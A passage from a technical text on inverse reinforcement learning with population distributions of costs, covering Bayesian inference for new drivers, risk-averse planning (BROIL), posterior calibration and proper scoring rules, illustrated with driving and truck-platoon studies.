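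The change also needs to be large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct two environments that meet the condition, but in which actions barely affect the next state. An expert who wants to be in state 1 behaves almost exactly like one who wants to avoid it, so a learner with limited data could recover the true reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment where actions do matter, acting on the reversed reward would lose about 4.8 units of value, on a scale where staying in state 1 forever is worth 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between their sets of potential changes.

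Before comparing fitted costs, the analyst should give every fit the same anchor, feature units, discount factor and β. It is safer to compare quantities that don't depend on the potential. Over T steps, a potential adds Φ(start) − γᵀΦ(end) to a trajectory's total cost, so it cancels out of the difference in cost between two trajectories with the same start, end and length. Under every cost in the table, going from far to near and back costs 0.9 more than staying far for two steps. Van der Laan and colleagues prove a related result, that the difference in value between two policies is the same under −log π as under the true cost.

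The baseline for any distribution of costs should be a model in which everyone shares the direction of θ and only β varies. For 20 drivers and four features, this baseline has 23 free parameters, while separate weights for each driver require 80. The comparison should use held-out trips, preferably in situations absent from the training data. If the baseline predicts those trips equally well, the data provide no evidence that the drivers have different priorities.

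The drivers may share a cost even if separate weights predict better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that a shared-cost model with a preset β for each demonstrator can learn a badly wrong reward, because maximum likelihood tends to fit frequent mistakes as preferences. Separate weights could therefore predict better because they capture each driver's habitual errors. The analyst can test other explanations by keeping one cost and letting something else vary, such as the rate of random slips or the planning horizon. Ozkan and Ma's three candidate horizons would be enough to start with.

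## Predicting and acting with a learned distribution of costs

A learned distribution of costs is most useful for predicting or acting for a new person, whose behaviour the learner has observed for only a few seconds. The learner has already fitted the population distribution G to other people's demonstrations, and may now have to predict what this person will do next or choose an action on their behalf. It has to keep the possible costs separate when predicting, but to act it must make a single choice that takes all of them into account.

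### Inferring a new person's costs

G serves as the prior, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for the newcomer's weights after an observed trajectory ξ:

p(θ | ξ) ∝ G(θ) p(ξ | θ).

For a mixture, this is the E-step of expectation-maximization applied to one more demonstration, with the cost functions held fixed. For a continuous G, the learner can draw many values of θ from G and weight each by p(ξ | θ). Neither calculation refits the cost functions, so a car could run either one while driving.

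In the first section's braking example, a driver with weights (1, 1, 1) prefers firm braking by 1 unit of cost, and a comfort-loving driver with weights (2, 1, 1) prefers easing off by 5. With β = 1, the first type brakes firmly 73 percent of the time and the second 0.7 percent. Suppose 30 percent of drivers are the first type. If a new driver brakes firmly once, the probability that they are the first type rises from 30 to 98 percent. If they ease off instead, it falls only to 10 percent, because the first type also eases off 27 percent of the time. The predicted chance that the driver brakes firmly next time is 72 percent after firm braking and 8 percent after easing off.

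Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that the new trajectory comes from the same population as the old ones. If it doesn't, the learner may assign the new person to a wrong type with high confidence, as with the indifferent person in the two-option example. The total probability of the trajectory, Σ ρₖ p(ξ | θₖ), can help detect this. If it is far lower than for comparable trajectories from people known to belong to the population, the new person probably fits none of the types.

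### Predicting by sampling costs

The prediction for a new trajectory ξ′ averages the predictions of the possible costs:

p(ξ′ | ξ) = Σₖ p(θₖ | ξ) p(ξ′ | θₖ).

Averaging the costs before predicting gives a different answer from averaging the predictions. Suppose that three routes, L, M and R, cost 0, 6 and 10 to type A and 10, 6 and 0 to type B, and that a traveller is equally likely to be either type. With β = 1, each type takes M 0.25 percent of the time, so that is the correct prediction. The average costs are 5, 6 and 5, and a traveller with those costs would take M 16 percent of the time.

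A program samples from the correct prediction by drawing a θ from the posterior and then a trajectory from p(ξ′ | θ). Driving studies often replace the second draw with a planner that finds the lowest-cost trajectory for the sampled θ. This takes less computation but leaves out the variation in a driver's behaviour under a fixed cost function.

Ozkan and Ma use such a planner in *Distributed Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Human-Leading Heavy-Duty Truck Platoon*, where three automated trucks follow one driven by a person. They first learn a t-copula over the leader's cost weights from simulator recordings, as in the car-following study. The controller then repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

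1. The first automated truck draws ten sets of weights and plans the leader's next second of driving under each.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the ten predicted accelerations, cut off at the lowest and highest of them.
3. It chooses its own acceleration to keep a 5-metre gap and match the leader's speed, while satisfying its limits on acceleration and spacing with at least 95 percent probability.
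4. It sends samples of its own planned acceleration to the truck behind, which plans in the same way.

The second and third automated trucks must also keep their largest spacing error below that of the truck in front, so that errors shrink along the platoon. Ozkan and Ma compared this controller with one that uses only the mean predicted acceleration. The table gives averages over 100 simulations of one traffic scenario.

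| Automated truck | Violations, full distribution | Violations, mean only | Largest spacing error, full distribution | Largest spacing error, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.19 m | 0.78 m |
| Second | 0.34 | 5.80 | 0.15 m | 0.28 m |
| Third | 0.43 | 3.73 | 0.14 m | 0.28 m |

The full distribution clearly improved control, although both controllers were well within the 95 percent target. Each simulation had 750 steps, so even 5.80 violations is less than 1 percent of the steps. The spacing errors were small compared with the 5-metre gap.

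The main weakness of the test is that no person drove the leading truck. Ozkan and Ma simulated the leader with the learned cost model itself, so the followers' predictions were guaranteed to come from the right distribution. The results show how much a controller gains from knowing that distribution, but not whether the distribution describes the driver. Using the held-out human recordings as the leader would test both. A third controller, with the same mean and a generic error margin, would show whether the followers need learned costs or just some allowance for error.

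Ten samples are also few for a 95 percent guarantee. If the leader's actual acceleration is an independent draw from the same distribution, it falls outside the range of the ten samples with probability 2/11, or 18 percent. The controller treats such accelerations as impossible. The controller still met its target, probably because most of these accelerations were too mild to push a truck past its limits.

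### Acting on the average cost

When the learner acts for the newcomer, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues recommend the policy with the highest expected reward over the possible types. Let f_π(s, a) be the discounted amount of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let zₖ be the probability of type k given the observed trajectory. In terms of costs, the expected total is

Σₖ zₖ Σ f_π(s, a) cₖ(s, a) = Σ f_π(s, a) [Σₖ zₖ cₖ(s, a)],

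where the sums without a subscript run over all states and actions. The bracket on the right is a single cost function, the probability-weighted average of the types' costs. The learner can therefore merge the costs and solve one ordinary planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the posterior mean reward rests on the same step.

The step requires f_π to be the same for every type, so the policy can't depend on anything learned about the person while acting. In the route example, either side costs 5 on average, but asking the traveller would reduce the cost to 0. A question is therefore worth asking if it costs less than 5, but the averaged cost function leaves out the benefit of the answer.

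Averaging can also cancel out opposing preferences, even when every type's preference is strong. In the highway test, drivers in the "Safe" style avoid collisions, while those in the "Demolition" style seek them. If the two styles were equally likely and their weights on collisions were equal and opposite, the merged reward function would neither reward nor penalize hitting other cars. This problem did not arise in the test because the new trajectory came from "Student", whose aversion to collisions the learner could infer.

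The next table compares averaging with a rule that minimises the worst cost to either type. Its last two columns repeat the calculation with all of B's costs doubled.

| Route | Type A | Type B | Average | Worst case | Average, B doubled | Worst case, B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With the original costs, averaging always picks L or R, whatever the probabilities of the types, because at least one of them has an expected cost of 5 or less, while M costs 6. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities and always picks M. Even if the traveller is 99 percent likely to be type A, the rule picks M, which is sure to cost 6, over a side with an expected cost of 0.1.

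Doubling B's costs makes R the choice under both rules. But B's behaviour would stay the same if β were halved at the same time, so we can't tell from demonstrations which version of the costs is right. One solution is to scale each type's costs to run from 0 to 10, but this assumes that A's worst route is as bad for A as B's worst route is for B. The analyst should state this judgment about how to compare people's losses.

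### Hedging against the worst rewards

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the average with the worst cases. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where R is a reward drawn from the posterior and ψ measures how well policy π does under it. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is here the average of ψ over, say, the 5 percent of rewards under which the policy does worst. Setting λ = 1 gives the policy for the mean reward, and λ = 0 considers only the worst cases.

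Brown and colleagues include the average because pure caution can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They prefer CVaR to a simple percentile, which ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are and is much harder to optimise. For a finite sample of N rewards,

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1 / 0.05N) Σᵢ max(σ − ψᵢ, 0)].

At the best σ, only rewards with ψ below σ contribute to the sum. Because value is linear in f_π, the problem is a linear program. A laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

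In the route example, if the traveller must take one fixed route, BROIL picks M when λ is below 0.8. But BROIL also allows randomised policies, and tossing a coin between L and R has an expected cost of 5 for both types, so it beats M at every λ. The coin toss is a good hedge when the same decision is repeated many times, because the costs average out. Someone who travels only once has an even chance of a cost of 10, the outcome that caution was supposed to prevent.

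ψ can be either the policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Brown and colleagues compared the two versions on a small grid with white and red cells, where a single demonstration avoided red but didn't show what to do from the top right corner. The policy for the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells. At λ = 0, the policy for the first version also took a shortcut, through one red cell, because some posterior rewards penalized white cells too. The policy for the second version avoided red completely.

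Subtracting the demonstrator's return also cancels any amount that a sampled reward adds equally to the return of every policy, as a potential does when all policies start in the same state. In the first version, that amount could determine which rewards count as the worst. Neither version solves the problem of scale, because doubling a reward also doubles the difference.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. At each step, its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward, and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. Because the same trajectories are used for every reward, each step needs no more driving or robot time than ordinary policy learning.

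In one test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish in a white area without straying into the grey border. The researchers gave it three pairs of human-controlled trajectories and indicated which of each pair was better. PG-BROIL's cautious policy collected 8.4 pieces per 100 steps, while a policy optimised for the posterior mean reward collected 1.6. The mean reward was about as high for staying in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot could score well under it while collecting little. But many of the sampled rewards penalised being in the white area, and collecting rubbish was the only behaviour that scored well under nearly all of them.

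The reported gain is probably somewhat larger than a user would get, because Javed and colleagues report the best of several values of λ (0.8), and a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way. Values near 0 also made learning unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 was worse than the one with λ = 0.2, on average and in the worst cases.

These methods hedge against uncertainty about one demonstrator's reward. The same formula also works with the population distribution G, for example to set a bus's default driving style. The worst 5 percent of rewards then belong to the passengers whom the style suits least. More demonstrations can't remove the need for this hedging, because passengers differ in what they prefer.

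### How good the posterior has to be

A risk-averse policy depends on the tail of the posterior, which approximations often get wrong. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that safe imitation in fields such as medicine requires a degree of confidence in the learned rewards, and introduces AVRIL, a fast variational method for estimating those rewards. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with their own variational method, QVIRL, and with the slower sampler ValueWalk, which they used as the standard. They tested the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with five short demonstrations.

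In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns show how every policy scores on ValueWalk's posterior. "Cautious" policies maximise the average over the worst tenth of rewards in the method's own posterior.

| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
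| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Caution helped AVRIL a lot, but mainly because its mean-reward policy was worse than random. For QVIRL, caution lowered the average by 17 points and raised the worst tenth by less than one point, which is well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL estimates the tail less accurately than the mean. With a posterior like this, planning for the mean reward would have been better.

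### The average of all compatible rewards

Sometimes the learner has a demonstrator's policy but no informative prior for choosing among the rewards that explain it. For this case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning with the average, or centroid, of the compatible rewards. The goal is to transfer behaviour to a new environment, where compatible rewards can lead to different policies. Lazzati and Metelli consider picking an arbitrary reward too optimistic, and planning for the worst one too conservative and hard to compute.

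The set of compatible rewards is infinite, so its centroid depends on where one cuts the set off. The usual choice limits each reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies over others, since more of the permitted rewards lead to them. They instead limit the value of each state and the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the state's value. Every relevant policy then gets an equal volume of rewards, and the centroid has a simple formula:

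- For an optimal expert, the reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.
- Under maximum causal entropy, it is log π(a | s).
- Under Ramachandran and Amir's model, it is log π(a | s) minus the log probability of the most frequent action in that state.

The second formula is the cost −log π from the previous section with its sign reversed. The centroid therefore contains no more information than the action frequencies, and planning with it favours repeating the demonstrated actions. In the near-and-far example, the driver chooses "far" 71 percent of the time in both states. If a fault swapped the effects of the two actions, a planner using the centroid would keep choosing "far" and stay close to the car in front, whereas a driver who dislikes being near, as under cost A, would switch to "near" to keep their distance.

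Lazzati and Metelli found a similar pattern in simulations. When they reversed the four directions of movement in a 10 × 10 grid, the centroid policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in states the expert had visited. This may be a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the reward. But for achieving the person's aims in a changed environment, a restricted cost, such as a weighted sum of a few features, is more useful if the restriction is right.

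### Testing the predicted spread

A model can predict the average trajectory perfectly and still be wrong about how much people vary. Suppose a driver passes a junction at 10 metres per second in half of the recordings and at 20 in the other half. All three forecasts in the table have the correct mean of 15 metres per second.

| Forecast | Error of the mean | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15 | 0 | 5.0 |
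| 10 or 20, equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 or 30, equally likely | 0 | 7.5 |

The error of the mean, the kind of measure that both the car-following and truck-platoon studies report, can't distinguish the correct forecast from one with no spread or one with three times the correct spread. Squared error has the same limitation because it rewards only a correct mean, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

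The last column uses the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) defines it as

CRPS = E|y − x| − ½ E|x − x′|,

where y is the recorded value and x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises draws far from the recorded value, and the second gives credit for spread. If the forecast is a single number, the score is just the absolute error, as *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) notes. The score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution achieves the best score on average.

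For whole trajectories, the energy score replaces absolute differences with distances between vectors. Suppose a driver's speed at two successive junctions is either 10 at both or 20 at both, with equal probability. A forecast that draws the two speeds independently matches the correct forecast's expected CRPS at each junction, but its expected energy score is worse, at 4.3 compared with 3.5. The energy score can therefore detect whether sampled costs produce trajectories whose speeds vary together as the driver's do, which is the purpose of fitting a copula to the weights. It needs only samples, so it also works for models that run a planner on each sampled cost.

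If the model gives a probability for every trajectory, held-out log-likelihood is another strictly proper test, and it can reveal differences that task performance doesn't show. When Bajgar and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 points and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of action values, scored 20.0. But QVIRL's average log-likelihood on held-out expert actions was −2.09, while IQ-Learn's was −12.43. IQ-Learn often gave almost no probability to what the expert did. If these figures are averages per action, as they appear to be, even QVIRL did worse than guessing evenly among Pong's six actions, which would score −1.79.

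Coverage is easier to interpret. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) measures how often the true parameters fall inside the region that should contain them with a given probability. Calibration is perfect when this frequency equals the given probability at every level. In the 100 grids, QVIRL's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward of a state 90.1 percent of the time, ValueWalk's 88.8 percent, and AVRIL's only 52.1 percent, so AVRIL was badly overconfident.

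Coverage of costs can be tested only in simulation, where the true costs are known, but coverage of behaviour can be tested on real people. Suppose drivers' ideal accelerations have a variance of 0.5, and each driver's scatter around the ideal adds another 0.5. A model that samples costs correctly but always plans the lowest-cost trajectory leaves out the scatter, so its 90 percent intervals contain only about 76 percent of recorded accelerations. Estimation error in a two-stage fit widens the intervals, which can offset the missing scatter and make the coverage look right.

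A model that gives every driver the population's interval can have perfect coverage without learning anything about individual drivers. A proper scoring rule would favour a model that correctly narrows the interval for each driver. The analyst should hold out all trips by some drivers to test predictions for new drivers, and some of a known driver's trips to test predictions for that driver.

The truck-platoon study has 50 test runs for each of its three drivers. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a 90 percent coverage rate is about 4 percentage points. Fifty runs are therefore usually enough to detect a true rate of 76 percent, but not one of 85 percent, so the existing recordings could already show whether the learned costs produce far too little variation.
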